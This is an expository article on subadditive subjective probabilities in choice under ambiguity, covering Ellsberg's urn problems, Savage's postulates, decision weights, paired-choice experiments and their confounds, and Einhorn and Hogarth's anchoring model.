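# Subadditive subjective probabilities in choice under ambiguity, and the paired-choice tests for them

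## Known chances, unknown chances and probabilities that sum to one

Decision theory studies how people choose, and how they ought to choose, when they do not know what will happen. It usually describes a person's uncertainty with numbers that obey the laws of probability. Under these laws, the probabilities of an event and its complement (the event not happening) sum to one. If the chance of rain tomorrow is 30 percent, the chance of no rain is 70 percent. Some people make choices that fit only with numbers for an event and its complement that sum to less than one. The literature calls these numbers subadditive subjective probabilities.

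The standard example is a thought experiment from Ellsberg (1961), *Risk, Ambiguity and the Savage Axioms*. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. A second urn also holds 100 red and black balls, but in an undisclosed mix, so it may contain anywhere from 0 to 100 red balls. Someone will draw a ball at random. A bet on red pays $100 if the ball is red and nothing if it is black, and a bet on black pays the reverse. Ellsberg first asks which colour a person would rather bet on within each urn, and supposes that the person is indifferent. He then asks whether the person would rather bet on red from the known urn or from the unknown one, and asks the same about black.

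A bet on the known urn is risky because the person knows the chance of winning. A bet on the unknown urn is ambiguous because the person does not know the chance, or knows only that it lies in some range. The two questions form a paired test. Someone who takes the known urn both times is "risky on both sides", and someone who takes the unknown urn both times is "ambiguous on both sides". Ellsberg expected most readers to be risky on both sides and a small minority to be ambiguous on both sides, based on replies he had gathered informally.

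Asking about both colours helps show whether suspicion alone explains a person's choices. A person may avoid betting on red from the unknown urn only because they think whoever filled it put in very few red balls. But few red balls means many black ones, so the same suspicion makes black from that urn a good bet.

Ellsberg never lets the person pick colour and urn together, and does not announce in advance which bets will follow. Otherwise the person could toss a coin to choose the colour and then bet on the unknown urn. With r red balls out of 100, the chance of winning would be ½ × r/100 + ½ × (100 − r)/100, which is one half whatever r is, so the bet would no longer be ambiguous.

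### Risk and ambiguity

A roulette wheel involves risk, since anyone can work out the chances. Ellsberg's examples of ambiguity include the performance of a new president and the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent. He used the word for a quality of a person's information that depends on its amount, type and reliability, and on how far the sources agree. Ambiguity falls short of complete ignorance. The person facing the unknown urn knows quite a lot about it, including that every ball is red or black, but lacks a good reason to base a decision on any one mix.

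Einhorn and Hogarth (1983), in *Ambiguity and Uncertainty in Probabilistic Inference*, define ambiguity so that it grows with the number of possible proportions a person cannot rule out, not with how widely those proportions are spread. Suppose an urn contains either only red balls or only black balls, and you do not know which. The two possible proportions of red, zero and one, are as far apart as they can be, but Einhorn and Hogarth count the ambiguity as low because you can rule out every other proportion.

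In 1921 the economist Frank Knight separated "risk" from "uncertainty" by whether objective probabilities exist. Where they do not, he thought, people form an estimate and treat it like any other probability. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, point out that this is nearly the reverse of the idea writers often credit to him, that people facing unknown chances do without probabilities. Knight also compared a man who knows the proportions in an urn with a man who knows only the colours, and concluded that the second man would have to act as though the chances were equal. Ellsberg discovered this comparison late in his own work.

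A preference for known over unknown chances counts as ambiguity aversion when beliefs about the event cannot explain it. Whether beliefs can explain it depends on how one measures them.

### Reading a probability off a bet

Frank Ramsey, in the 1920s, and Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), inferred a person's probabilities from their choices between bets. Both used expected utility theory, in which a person multiplies the utility of each outcome (how much it is worth to them) by its probability, adds the products and chooses the option with the largest total. For example, a half chance of $100, and otherwise nothing, has an expected utility of ½u($100) + ½u($0), where u is utility. The theory is called "subjective" when the probabilities are the person's own.

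Now take two bets with the same prize, one that pays $100 if event A occurs and one that pays $100 if event B occurs. Their expected utilities differ by

[P(A) − P(B)] × [u($100) − u($0)].

The second bracket is positive for anyone who prefers $100 to nothing, so the choice depends only on the first bracket. It therefore shows which event the person thinks is more likely, however cautious or reckless they are with money. Savage made it a postulate that the size of the prize must not affect which event a person prefers to bet on. *On rereading Savage* (Pawitan and Lee, 2021) illustrates this with a horse race in which someone who would rather bet on horse B than on horse A for a $100 prize should still choose B when the prize is $200.

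In Ellsberg's example, the captains at a cricket match throw a die to decide who bats first. Australia bats first if the die shows a one, and England does otherwise. The economist George Shackle had argued that before a single throw, the only meaningful answer to "Who will bat first?" is that we do not know. Ellsberg replied that he would bet on England and offer good odds, and that this bet gives the statement "England is more likely" its meaning.

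A single choice does not show whether a person assigns probabilities. Suppose the captains toss a coin instead, and a person is indifferent between betting on heads and betting on tails. They may assign a probability of one half to each, or they may assign no probabilities and look only at the worst outcome of each bet, which is the same for both. To tell these cases apart, an observer needs more choices, and those choices must be consistent with each other in a particular way.

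"Hanging together" requires, among other things, that if A is likelier than B, then not-A is less likely than not-B. Savage derives this rule about complements from his sure-thing principle, which says that a choice between two bets should not depend on an outcome they share. Suppose that in a race between horses A, B and C, a person prefers a ticket that pays $100 if A wins to one that pays $100 if B wins. Making both tickets also pay $100 if C wins should not change that preference. The first ticket now pays unless B wins and the second pays unless A wins, so the person should also prefer betting against B to betting against A. In Ellsberg's urns, black is the complement of red, so a person who strictly prefers the known urn for both colours breaks the rule.

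When choices satisfy all seven of Savage's postulates, the person behaves as if maximising expected utility with a single probability measure. That measure is additive: for two events that cannot both occur,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B),

and the probability that something or other happens is one. An event E and its complement cannot both occur, and between them they cover every possibility. Hence P(E) + P(not-E) = 1.

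Ramsey assumed expected utility and used it to measure belief directly. As Machina and Siniscalchi describe his method, it starts with a proposition whose truth the person does not care about for its own sake. The person gets one prize if it is true and another if it is false. If they are always indifferent to swapping the prizes, their degree of belief in the proposition is one half. By this test, someone who is indifferent between the two colours in the unknown urn has a degree of belief of one half in red, just as with the known urn.

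For other degrees Ramsey looked for a sure outcome that the person finds just as good as the bet. Let the bet have utility b if R is true and c if R is false, and let the person be indifferent between the bet and a utility of a for certain. Ramsey defined the degree of belief in R as

(a − c) / (b − c)

and required the ratio to come out the same whatever utilities the bet involves. Additivity is already inside that requirement. Say that a ticket worth 1 if R is true and 0 if it is false is as good as x for certain, and that the reverse ticket, worth 0 if R is true and 1 if it is false, is as good as y for certain. The original ticket gives R a degree of x. The reverse ticket gives R a degree of (y − 1)/(0 − 1), which is 1 − y. The answers have to agree, so x + y = 1, and y is the degree of belief in not-R.

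Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti also gave an argument for additivity based on money. Pawitan and Lee present it as a game. John names a price for a ticket that pays $100 if some event occurs, and Patrick then decides whether John has to buy or sell the ticket at that price. If John thinks the chance is 25 percent, he names $25, because at $10 he might have to sell too cheaply and at $40 he might have to pay too much. If he instead prices two tickets, one on red and one on black, at $40 each, Patrick buys both for $80 and collects $100 whatever the colour. If the two prices had totalled more than $100, Patrick would have sold John both tickets. Ramsey and de Finetti proved that, in general, prices are safe from a sure loss if and only if they obey the rules of additive probability.

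The argument depends on John having to buy or sell each ticket at the same price. If John would pay at most $40 for either ticket and would sell neither for less than $60, Patrick could not exploit him, even though the buying prices add up to only $80. Pawitan and Lee accept that a real John may feel differently about buying and selling.

### Decision weights

A theory can keep the utilities of expected utility without multiplying them by probabilities. In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) replaced probabilities with decision weights. A decision weight is how much an event counts in a person's choices. For instance, a person may know that the chance of winning is 0.5 but choose as if it counted for 0.45.

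An ambiguous event has no stated chance, so the weight attaches to the event itself. In *Risk Attitudes and Decision Weights*, Tversky and Wakker (1995) place only three conditions on this weight, W: an impossible event has weight zero, a certain event has weight one, and an event weighs at least as much as any event it includes. W is a probability if it is also additive, but it need not be. For example, a person may give red from the unknown urn a weight of 0.4 and black a weight of 0.4, while "red or black", which is certain, has a weight of one.

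The complementary sum is the weight of an event plus the weight of its complement, here 0.8. The two weights come from separate bets. In a bet on red, winning has a weight of 0.4 and losing can have the remaining 0.6, so the weights within that bet can sum to one. The shortfall appears only when the weight of winning a bet on red is added to the weight of winning a bet on black.

A weight also differs from a belief. A person can think red and black equally likely in the unknown urn and still give each a weight of 0.4 because they dislike betting on an unknown mix. By 1929, Ramsey had moved some way from a psychological reading of probability. In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a note from that year, he treats subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. On that reading, weights for complementary events that sum to less than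 one mean that the theory does not fit the choices, but they leave open whether the person holds odd beliefs or dislikes ambiguity.

One can also express an ambiguous bet as a known chance. If a person is indifferent between $100 on red from the unknown urn and a known 40 percent chance of $100, then 40 percent is the matching probability of red. Matching probabilities also have a complementary sum, which may differ from the sum of the weights because the weight a person gives a known chance may differ from the chance itself.

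### What "subadditive" means

Researchers use "subadditive" in conflicting senses. Einhorn and Hogarth call complementary probabilities "sub-additive" when they sum to less than one and "super-additive" when they sum to more than one. The weights of 0.4 and 0.4 are therefore sub-additive in their sense. Below, "subadditive" has their meaning unless otherwise noted.

Mathematicians mean something else. For them a weight is subadditive if the whole never weighs more than the sum of its parts, so that for any two events that cannot both occur

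W(A or B) ≤ W(A) + W(B).

For an event and its complement, the left side of this inequality is the weight of certainty, which is one, so their weights must sum to at least one. A weight that is subadditive in the mathematical sense therefore cannot be subadditive in Einhorn and Hogarth's sense. Einhorn and Hogarth use the term when the parts sum to less than the whole, while mathematicians use it when the whole is no greater than the sum of its parts.

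Amos Tversky and his co-authors follow the mathematicians, with limits. Their idea is that an event matters more when it turns impossibility into possibility, or possibility into certainty, than when it makes a possible thing somewhat likelier. For known chances, with w(p) as the weight of probability p, Tversky and Wakker define bounded subadditivity by two conditions:

w(q) ≥ w(p + q) − w(p), as long as p + q ≤ 1 − ε;

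1 − w(1 − q) ≥ w(p + q) − w(p), as long as p ≥ ε′.

Here ε and ε′ are constants, zero or larger, that keep the comparison steps away from the ends of the scale. The condition with ε is the mathematicians' inequality with its terms rearranged and covers steps up from zero. The condition with ε′ does the same for the last step to certainty. Such weights change steeply near zero and one and too little in between, a pattern called insensitivity.

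The constants determine how the conditions apply to complements. An event and its complement have chances that add up to one, so the mathematicians' inequality does not cover them if ε is above zero. The condition on the last step works in the opposite direction. If ε′ is zero, one may set p to zero, and the condition becomes w(q) + w(1 − q) ≤ 1. A weight can therefore be subadditive in both Tversky's bounded sense and Einhorn and Hogarth's sense.

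The economist David Schmeidler used the mathematicians' terms, which are the reverse of Einhorn and Hogarth's. His *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity* (1989) extends expected utility to probabilities that need not be additive, to cover cases such as Ellsberg's. In his theory, aversion to ambiguity corresponds to superadditive weights, for which W(A or B) is at least W(A) + W(B). The weights of an event and its complement therefore sum to at most one. The person with weights of 0.4 and 0.4 is superadditive in Schmeidler's terms and sub-additive in Einhorn and Hogarth's, although the choices described are the same.

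In an urn with two colours, superadditivity differs from a complementary sum below one only in that it also allows a sum of exactly one, because red and black are the only pair to compare. With three or more colours, superadditivity requires more, since the inequality must hold for every pair of mutually exclusive events, and a complementary sum below one establishes the inequality for only one pair.

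## From two choices to a sum below one

Ellsberg held that when people prefer the known urn for bets on either color, nobody can infer their probabilities for the unknown urn from those choices. Einhorn and Hogarth kept the probabilities but gave up additivity, so the probabilities of red and black in the unknown urn sum to less than one. They note that Ellsberg did not discuss sums of complementary probabilities, and refer the reader to the economist William Fellner. According to Machina and Siniscalchi, Fellner discovered the two-urn problem independently and, like Ellsberg, published on it in 1961.

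### The derivation

Let E be an event in the unknown urn, such as drawing red, and let every bet pay $100 or nothing. If a person uses decision weights, an ambiguous bet on E is worth

W(E)u($100) + [1 − W(E)]u($0).

A risky bet that wins with a known chance p is worth

w(p)u($100) + [1 − w(p)]u($0).

The risky bet is therefore better by

[w(p) − W(E)] × [u($100) − u($0)].

The second bracket is again positive, so a person who strictly prefers the risky bet on E must have

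W(E) < w(p).

In the other half of the paired test, the complement of E wins. The risky bet now wins with chance 1 − p, so a person who strictly prefers it again must have

W(not-E) < w(1 − p).

Adding the two lines gives

W(E) + W(not-E) < w(p) + w(1 − p).

If the person takes known chances at face value, w(p) is p and w(1 − p) is 1 − p, so the right side is one and the complementary sum of the ambiguous event is below one.

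Many people do not take known chances at face value. Tversky and Wakker show a typical curve for w, based on the median answers of 40 people:

w(p) = 0.77p^0.69 / [0.77p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69].

This curve gives a known chance of one half a weight of about 0.435, so the weights of the two colours in the known urn sum to 0.87. Someone with this curve who is risky on both sides has an ambiguous sum below 0.87. But a person who gives a known half a weight of 0.55 and each colour in the unknown urn a weight of 0.52 is also risky on both sides, and their ambiguous sum is 1.04.

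Einhorn and Hogarth point out that the choices show either that the sum for the unknown urn is below one or that the sum for the known urn is above one. An observer who has not measured w can conclude only that the unknown urn has the lower sum. The median curve suggests that a known-urn sum above one is unlikely for a typical person, but it does not rule it out for a particular person.

Matching probabilities restore the claim about one. Write m(E) for the matching probability of E, the known chance that the person finds just as good as the ambiguous bet. By definition, w(m(E)) = W(E). Since w rises with p, W(E) < w(p) implies m(E) < p, and W(not-E) < w(1 − p) implies m(not-E) < 1 − p. Hence

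m(E) + m(not-E) < 1,

whatever the shape of w. The person with weights of 0.55 and 0.52 has matching probabilities below one half for both colours, and these sum to less than one even though the weights do not. In exchange, the observer learns only how the person ranks ambiguous bets against known chances, and not how they weigh either against certainty.

The same result can be described by treating a bet on black as a bet against red. Sarin and Wakker (1998), in *Revealed Likelihood and Knightian Uncertainty*, compare the weight an event gets in bets on it and in bets against it. If red and black each have a weight of 0.4, red counts for 0.4 in a bet on red, where it wins, and for the remaining 0.6 in a bet on black, where it loses. With additive probabilities, red would count the same in both bets. The gap is 0.2, the same amount by which the weights of red and black, which sum to 0.8,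 fall short of one. Sarin and Wakker read this gap as pessimism, in which people who do not know the chance of winning understate it and exaggerate the chance of losing. Bets against events are common outside the laboratory, since people who buy insurance or pay for safety measures are thinking about an event they want to avoid.

### Why an additive person has to switch

Suppose a person's probabilities are additive and they strictly prefer the risky bet on E. Then P(E) < p, so P(not-E) = 1 − P(E) > 1 − p, and they must prefer the ambiguous bet on not-E. For instance, someone who thinks the unknown urn holds 40 red balls and 60 black ones should bet on red from the known urn and on black from the unknown one.

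It is easy to get this the wrong way round. A person who takes the known urn twice looks consistent, and a person who changes urns looks fickle, but additive probabilities require the change. With a known chance of one half, no ties and known chances at face value, the four possible answers imply the following:

| Bet on red | Bet on black | Weights of red and black in the unknown urn | Can they be additive? |
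|---|---|---|---|
| Known urn | Known urn | Both below 0.5 | No, the sum is below one |
| Known urn | Unknown urn | Red below 0.5, black above | Yes |
| Unknown urn | Known urn | Red above 0.5, black below | Yes |
| Unknown urn | Unknown urn | Both above 0.5 | No, the sum is above one |

A single choice on a colour that the experimenter assigns proves nothing about additivity, because additive weights allow either answer about red.

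### A sum below one that leaves no trace

Given the premises, choosing the known urn for both colors implies a sum below one, but a person can have a sum below one without choosing that way. Suppose a person's matching probabilities are 0.55 for red and 0.35 for black, which sum to 0.90. If the known urn gives a one-half chance of winning, they choose the unknown urn for red, because 0.55 is more than 0.5, and the known urn for black, because 0.35 is less. They switch urns between the two colors, just as an additive person would.

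A different known urn would expose the shortfall. If it held 60 red balls and 40 black ones, the person would take it for red, since 0.55 is less than 0.60, and for black, since 0.35 is less than 0.40. In general, a person is risky on both sides when

m(E) < p < 1 − m(not-E).

For this person, p has to lie between 0.55 and 0.65. The width of this interval, 0.10, again equals the amount by which the sum falls short of one. If the shortfall is small, the interval is narrow, and an experimenter who uses a single value of p can easily miss it.

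This is one reason it matters that Ellsberg first asked which colour people preferred within each urn. If a person is indifferent between red and black in the unknown urn, the two matching probabilities are equal. Any sum below one then puts both of them below one half, and the interval is centred on one half. With 0.45 for each colour, for example, it runs from 0.45 to 0.55. A known chance of one half therefore reveals any shortfall, however small, for people with no favourite colour, but when a person has a favourite, a switch leaves open whether the sum is below one.

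### When the person picks the colour

One choice can be enough if the person is free to choose the colour. In *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023) used one urn with 49 white balls and 51 red ones, and another with 100 green and yellow balls in an unknown mix. Participants could bet on white, on green or on yellow.

Someone with additive probabilities would not bet on white. If they think yellow has a chance above 49 percent, they would bet on yellow. Otherwise, they must think green has a chance of at least 51 percent, so they would bet on green. If someone does bet on white, their matching probabilities for green and yellow are each at most 0.49, so the sum is at most 0.98. Of the 58 people who faced these three bets without further explanation, 26 (45 percent) bet on white.

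Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021), in *Randomize at your own Risk*, divided the decision into two steps. In one part of their experiment, 84 people each picked red or blue as their winning colour. They then chose between a bag with one red and one blue chip and a bag with two chips whose colours they did not know. About half chose the known bag, although it paid €10 for a win and the unknown bag paid €10.20.

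The inference from one choice is a little weaker here, because it assumes that people think ahead to the choice of bag when they pick a colour. Someone with additive probabilities might pick red because they like red, then think that the unknown bag probably holds more blue and take the known bag. Kuzmics and colleagues avoid this problem by offering all three bets at once.

### The three-colour problem

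Ellsberg's other problem uses only one urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. A person first chooses between a $100 bet on red and a $100 bet on black, then between a bet on red or yellow and a bet on black or yellow. Ellsberg found that people very often chose "red" in the first choice and "black or yellow" in the second.

Both of these bets have known chances, one third for red and two thirds for "black or yellow". The bets that people turned down are ambiguous, because the chance of black may be anything from zero to two thirds, and the chance of "red or yellow" may be anything from one third to one.

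If probabilities are additive, the two answers contradict each other. Choosing red over black implies P(red) > P(black). Adding P(yellow) to both sides gives P(red or yellow) > P(black or yellow), but the second answer implies the opposite. The two questions differ only in what the bets pay if the ball is yellow, and within each question both bets pay the same on yellow. The answers therefore violate the sure-thing principle.

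The problem is also a paired test in disguise, because "red or yellow" is the complement of black. The choice of red shows that W(black) < w(1/3), and the choice of "black or yellow" shows that W(red or yellow) < w(2/3). Adding them gives

W(black) + W(red or yellow) < w(1/3) + w(2/3).

If the person takes known chances at face value, the complementary sum of black is below one. On Tversky and Wakker's curve the right side is about 0.88, so the caution about known chances in the two-urn case applies here too.

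Every bet depends on the same draw from the same urn, so a preference for one container over another cannot explain the answers. Ellsberg also moved his two-urn problem into a single urn, to relate its choices clearly to Savage's postulates. In this version, the balls from the unknown urn are marked I, those from the known urn are marked II, and all 200 are mixed together. Half of the balls carry a I, so if a person is indifferent between betting on red I and betting on black I, additivity gives each a probability of one quarter. Red II also has a probability of one quarter, since it covers 50 of the 200 balls. A strict preference for red II over red I is then enough to violate the postulates.

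Letting people pick their colour has less effect in a three-colour urn than in a two-colour one. *A Variation on Ellsberg* (Eliaz and Ortoleva, 2011) used a bag of 60 chips, 20 of them black and the rest red or green. Participants could bet $20 on one colour. Of the 80 people whose answers across the whole questionnaire formed a consistent ranking, 67 preferred black.

If the preference for black is strict, red and green each get less weight than a known chance of one third. But red and green are not complements, because the ball may also be black. Suppose a person takes the known chances at face value and gives weights of 0.3 each to red and green, and 0.7 each to "black or green" and "black or red". This person will bet on black, and their weights are not additive, since the weights of red and green sum to 0.6 while "red or green" gets two thirds. Yet the weights of red and "black or green"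 sum to one, as do those of green and "black or red". An experimenter needs Ellsberg's second question to show a complementary sum below one in such an urn.

### Ties

The derivation requires strict preferences. An additive person who gives red and black a probability of one half each is indifferent between the urns in both choices. If they have to choose, they may take the known urn twice for no particular reason, and an observer will wrongly infer that their probabilities sum to less than one.

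Eliaz and Ortoleva acknowledge that they cannot separate indifference from strict preference in their data. An additive person could choose black from the bag in their experiment only if red and green had a probability of exactly one third each. Although this condition is exact, it is also the most natural belief for someone who sees no reason to favour either colour. Letting people report a tie and then choosing for them at random does not solve the problem. Eliaz and Ortoleva explain that a person who dislikes ambiguity values the random choice because it can offset the unknown mix, and so may report a tie where there is none.

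A better remedy is to make the known bet slightly worse. This is why Kuzmics and colleagues put 49 white balls in their known urn, and why Baillon and colleagues added 20 cents to the ambiguous prize. Set the utility of nothing at zero. A person who prefers €10 on red from the known bag to €10.20 on red from the unknown one must then have

W(red) < w(1/2) × u(€10)/u(€10.20).

The fraction is below one, so W(red) is strictly less than w(1/2). Someone who thought the two chances were equal would have taken the extra 20 cents. However, this method misses mild ambiguity aversion. In the experiment by Kuzmics and colleagues, a person with a matching probability of 0.495 for each colour would bet on green or yellow, even though the two probabilities sum to 0.99. The number of people misclassified because of ties and errors is a separate question.

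Ellsberg had only informal evidence, but it favours a strict preference for the known urn over indifference. Indifferent people would have had no reason to pay more for a bet on the known urn or to defend choosing it. Yet Ellsberg reported that people would pay much less for a bet on the unknown urn than for one on the known urn, even after seeing a sample of one red and one black ball from the unknown urn. He also showed people that their choices conflicted with Savage's postulates and asked them to think again. Several economists and statisticians, including Savage, kept to their choices.

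### Is a prize from the unknown urn worth as much?

The derivation assumes that $100 is worth the same whichever urn it comes from, so utilities drop out. If people enjoy a prize less when they had to bet on unknown chances to win it, they can choose the urn with known chances both times and still have additive beliefs. Smith (1969), in *Measuring Nonmonetary Utilities in Uncertain Choices*, already presented this "utility interpretation" of Ellsberg's urn alongside the probabilistic one.

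Kovářík, Levin and Wang (2016), in *Ellsberg Paradox*, give a version in which people dislike complexity. The unknown urn is complicated to think about, and the person deducts a fixed amount δ from every outcome of a bet on it. Let the high prize be H and the low prize L, and let θ be the probability that the person gives to the winning colour. Kovářík and colleagues treat utility as equal to money, so the person prefers the unknown urn only if

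θ(H − δ) + (1 − θ)(L − δ) > ½(H + L),

which simplifies to

θ > ½ + δ/(H − L).

If the prizes are $100 and nothing and the deduction is $5, θ has to exceed 0.55. A person who gives red a probability of 0.53 and black a probability of 0.47 therefore takes the known urn for both colours. These probabilities sum to one, but an observer who ignores the deduction will conclude that they sum to less than one.

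One can test this account by raising the prize. If the prize doubles to $200 and the deduction stays at $5, the threshold falls to 0.525, and the same person now bets on red from the unknown urn. If people use decision weights instead, the size of the prize makes no difference, because it multiplies both sides of the comparison. But people may think harder when more money is at stake, and their estimates may then move closer to one half. Fewer of them would then choose the unknown urn, which would hide some of the effect. Kovářík and colleagues had 717 students rank four bets of increasing complexity. Some of the results were statistically weak, but the researchers took the results overall as evidence that complexity aversion matters alongside ambiguity aversion and separately from it.

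They also point to an experiment by Chew and co-authors (2013) on urns that hold either n red balls or 100 − n, with the rest black. As n rose from 50, people were willing to pay less for a bet. But when n reached 100, so the balls were either all red or all black, people valued the bet about as highly as one with a known one-half chance of winning. Someone who focused on the worst possible mix should have valued it least, since the chance of winning might be zero. Complexity fits the result better, because once the person knows which urn it is, there is nothing left to work out.

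*A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox* (2023) reports an experiment with 708 people from a nationally representative US sample, 55 percent of whom preferred a risky bet to an ambiguous bet that always had the better chance of winning. One ambiguous bet that is never worse than a known 50 percent chance pays if two balls drawn from an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue match in colour, with the first ball put back before the second is drawn. With 60 red balls and 40 blue ones, for example, the chance of winning is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. A dislike of ambiguous bets as such can explain why people avoid such a bet, but pessimism about the mix cannot. The same dislike might also affect choices in the ordinary paired test.

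Varying the prize size cannot rule out every version of this objection. Suppose a person values a prize from the unknown urn at 80 percent of the same prize from the known one, whatever its size. If they give each colour a probability of one half, they value a bet on either at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the prize. Even if the prize is doubled, they act as if each colour had a weight of 0.4 and the complementary sum were 0.8, but the shortfall comes from how they value the prize rather than what they believe about the urn.

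### Do beliefs stay the same between the questions?

The derivation adds a weight from one question to a weight from another, which makes sense only if the person's beliefs have not changed in between. For example, someone offered a bet on red might infer that red is scarce and give it a probability of 0.4. When then offered a bet on black, they might infer that black is the scarce colour instead and give it a probability of 0.4. They would choose the known urn both times. Their probabilities sum to one at each moment, but the observer is adding probabilities from two different moments.

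Ellsberg recognised that people might wonder what other bets the experimenter would offer. Later experimenters have tried to keep participants from inferring anything from the bets they are shown. Eliaz and Ortoleva handed out all their questions together, let people revise their answers, and offered every bet on red alongside the same bet on green. Kuzmics and colleagues went further by letting participants choose the colour themselves. Their participants made a single decision with all the bets in front of them, so their beliefs could not change between choices.

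### Suspicion that the urn is rigged

Betting on black protects a person who suspects that the unknown urn holds too few red balls, but only if the contents stay fixed. A person may instead suspect that the urn will contain too few balls of whichever colour they bet on. They might expect 40 red balls if they bet on red and 40 black balls if they bet on black. Because these beliefs are about different urn contents, the two probabilities need not sum to one, and the person can choose the urn with known contents for both colours without violating additivity.

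The suspicion is plausible, since an experimenter saves money whenever a participant loses. Charness, Karni and Levin (2012), in *Ambiguity Attitudes*, thought it explained part of the ambiguity aversion in earlier experiments, so they let participants choose their own colour. Each envelope held 36 slips, between 9 and 14 of them red and the rest green or blue. For each number of red slips, participants chose which colour to bet on.

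With 11 red slips, green and blue share the other 25, so an additive person gives at least one of them a chance of at least 12.5 in 36, higher than red's 11 in 36, and should not bet on red. Charness and colleagues classed people as ambiguity averse if they began betting on red at 11 slips or fewer and kept doing so as the number of red slips rose. In the experiment, 8.1 percent did this, while 60.2 percent chose as additive probabilities require. In further sessions the experimenters chose the ambiguous colour for participants, and the share of ambiguity-averse choices rose significantly.

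Suspicion therefore seems to explain some choices of the known urn, but the 8.1 percent probably understates how many people would still choose it without suspicion. People also chose their own colour in the other two experiments, yet 45 percent in one and about half in the other took the known bet. Charness and colleagues counted people as averse only if they gave up at least 1.5 chances in 36, or about 4 percentage points, whereas betting on white in the experiment by Kuzmics and colleagues meant giving up only one point. Charness and colleagues also paid for one of several decisions at random, which may lead people who dislike ambiguity to choose as if they did not.

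Even an honest experimenter usually knows something that the participant does not. *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference* argues that people may sensibly avoid bets in which they are the less informed party. In its experiment, nobody knew the contents of the urn, and participants preferred the ambiguous bet to the risky one. If that result holds more widely, a complementary sum below one may depend on someone else knowing more. Such caution has little purpose when participants choose the colour after the urn is filled, because an informed experimenter cannot then easily exploit them. But people may carry the caution over from situations where it protects them, so letting them choose the colour may not remove it.

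## Models that predict the size of the shortfall

Someone who chooses the known urn for both colours has matching probabilities that sum to less than one, but the two choices do not show whether the sum is 0.99 or 0.60. Predicting the size of the shortfall requires a model of how the person weights an ambiguous event. Some models attribute the shortfall to the person's estimate of the chance, and others to how the person chooses once they have an estimate.

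### Anchoring and mental simulation

Einhorn and Hogarth begin with a person who has a few unreliable reports. Suppose three witnesses saw a car leave the scene of an accident, and two say it was green while one says it was blue. In the model, the person anchors on the proportion who said green, 2/3, then adjusts it by imagining how the reports might have turned out instead. All three witnesses might have said green, which is a higher proportion, or only one or none might have, which are lower ones. If the person gives all these imagined results full and equal weight, the adjustment is the number of higher proportions minus the number of lower ones, divided by the number of witnesses. Here the adjustment is (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3, so the estimate drops from 2/3 to 1/3.

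Most people adjust less than this, and not everyone gives equal weight to higher and lower results. Einhorn and Hogarth therefore add two parameters. The first, θ, measures how unreliable the source seems, and so how much the imagined results matter. The second, β, sets the balance between higher and lower results. With n reports, of which a proportion p favour the event, the estimate is

S = p + (θ/n)(1 − p − p^β).

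The term 1 − p stands for the higher results and p^β for the lower ones. If β is below one, p^β is larger than p, so lower results get extra weight. The adjustment shrinks as the number of reports grows.

An urn comes with no reports to count, so for bets Einhorn and Hogarth drop n:

S(p) = p + θ(1 − p − p^β).

Here p is whatever chance the person starts from, such as one half for red, and θ measures the amount of ambiguity. Adding the same expression for the complement, which starts from 1 − p, gives

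S(p) + S(1 − p) = 1 + θ[1 − p^β − (1 − p)^β].

The sum is one if θ is zero, since the person then makes no adjustment, or if p is zero or one. It is also one if β is one, because the person then moves the estimates for an event and its complement towards one half by equal amounts, and the changes cancel out. Otherwise the sum is below one when β is below one, and above one when β is above one.

Take θ = 0.4 and β = 0.5:

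| Starting chance of the event | Adjusted chance of the event | Adjusted chance of its complement | Complementary sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.89 |

Einhorn and Hogarth compare S directly with known chances, so it works as a matching probability. At a starting chance of 0.5, the person prefers a known 0.5 chance to a bet on either colour. At a starting chance of 0.1, S for the unlikely event is 0.33, so the person prefers the ambiguous bet on it to a known 0.1 chance, but prefers a known 0.9 chance to the ambiguous bet on the complement. This switch in preference hides the shortfall, which would show only if the known chance offered against the unlikely event were between 0.33 and 0.44.

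With β = 0.5, the adjustment changes from upward to downward at a starting chance of about 0.38, which Einhorn and Hogarth call the cross-over point. If the known chance equals the starting chance, this person chooses the known-chance bet on both sides only when that chance is between 0.38 and 0.62.

Because of the cross-over, the model can account for another of Ellsberg's examples. One urn holds balls numbered 1 to 1,000, and a second holds 1,000 balls whose numbers are unknown. Many people would rather bet on drawing number 687 from the second urn. With θ still at 0.4, however, the model greatly overstates this preference. It gives that bet a matching probability of 0.39, so the person would choose it over a known 38% chance of winning. A plausible prediction for such an unlikely event needs a much smaller θ.

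### Judging what witnesses saw

Einhorn and Hogarth tested the model on 32 people, who read about hit-and-run accidents with between 2 and 27 witnesses. Some witnesses reported a green car and the rest a blue one. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that the car was a particular colour. They made 48 such judgements, and their answers to repeated problems were very similar (correlation 0.91).

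Fitting the model to the average judgements gave θ = 0.35 and β = 0.10. These are some of the sums for the two colours:

| Split of the reports | Witnesses | Sum of average judgements | Sum in the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All against none | 2 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 75 to 25 | 4 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| 60 to 40 | 5 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 60 to 40 | 10 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 50 to 50 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 50 to 50 | 20 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

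The model is broadly right that unanimous witnesses produce no shortfall and that the shortfall tends to shrink as witnesses are added. It predicts the size of the shortfall less accurately. When three of four witnesses agreed, the sum fell short by 0.17, more than twice as much as the model predicts.

Einhorn and Hogarth also fitted the model to each person, because averages can hide individual differences. For 18 of the 32 participants, the model predicted the judgements significantly better than the proportion of witnesses did. The fitted values imply a sum below one for 15 of these 18 people, above one for two and exactly one for the other. With one witness for each colour, one participant rated each colour at 0.38, for a sum of 0.76, and another rated each at 0.57, for a sum of 1.14.

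These sums do not by themselves show that additivity fails, because green and blue are not strictly complements. A car that one witness calls green and another calls blue might be turquoise. A person who allows for a third colour can give green and blue probabilities that sum to less than one without violating additivity.

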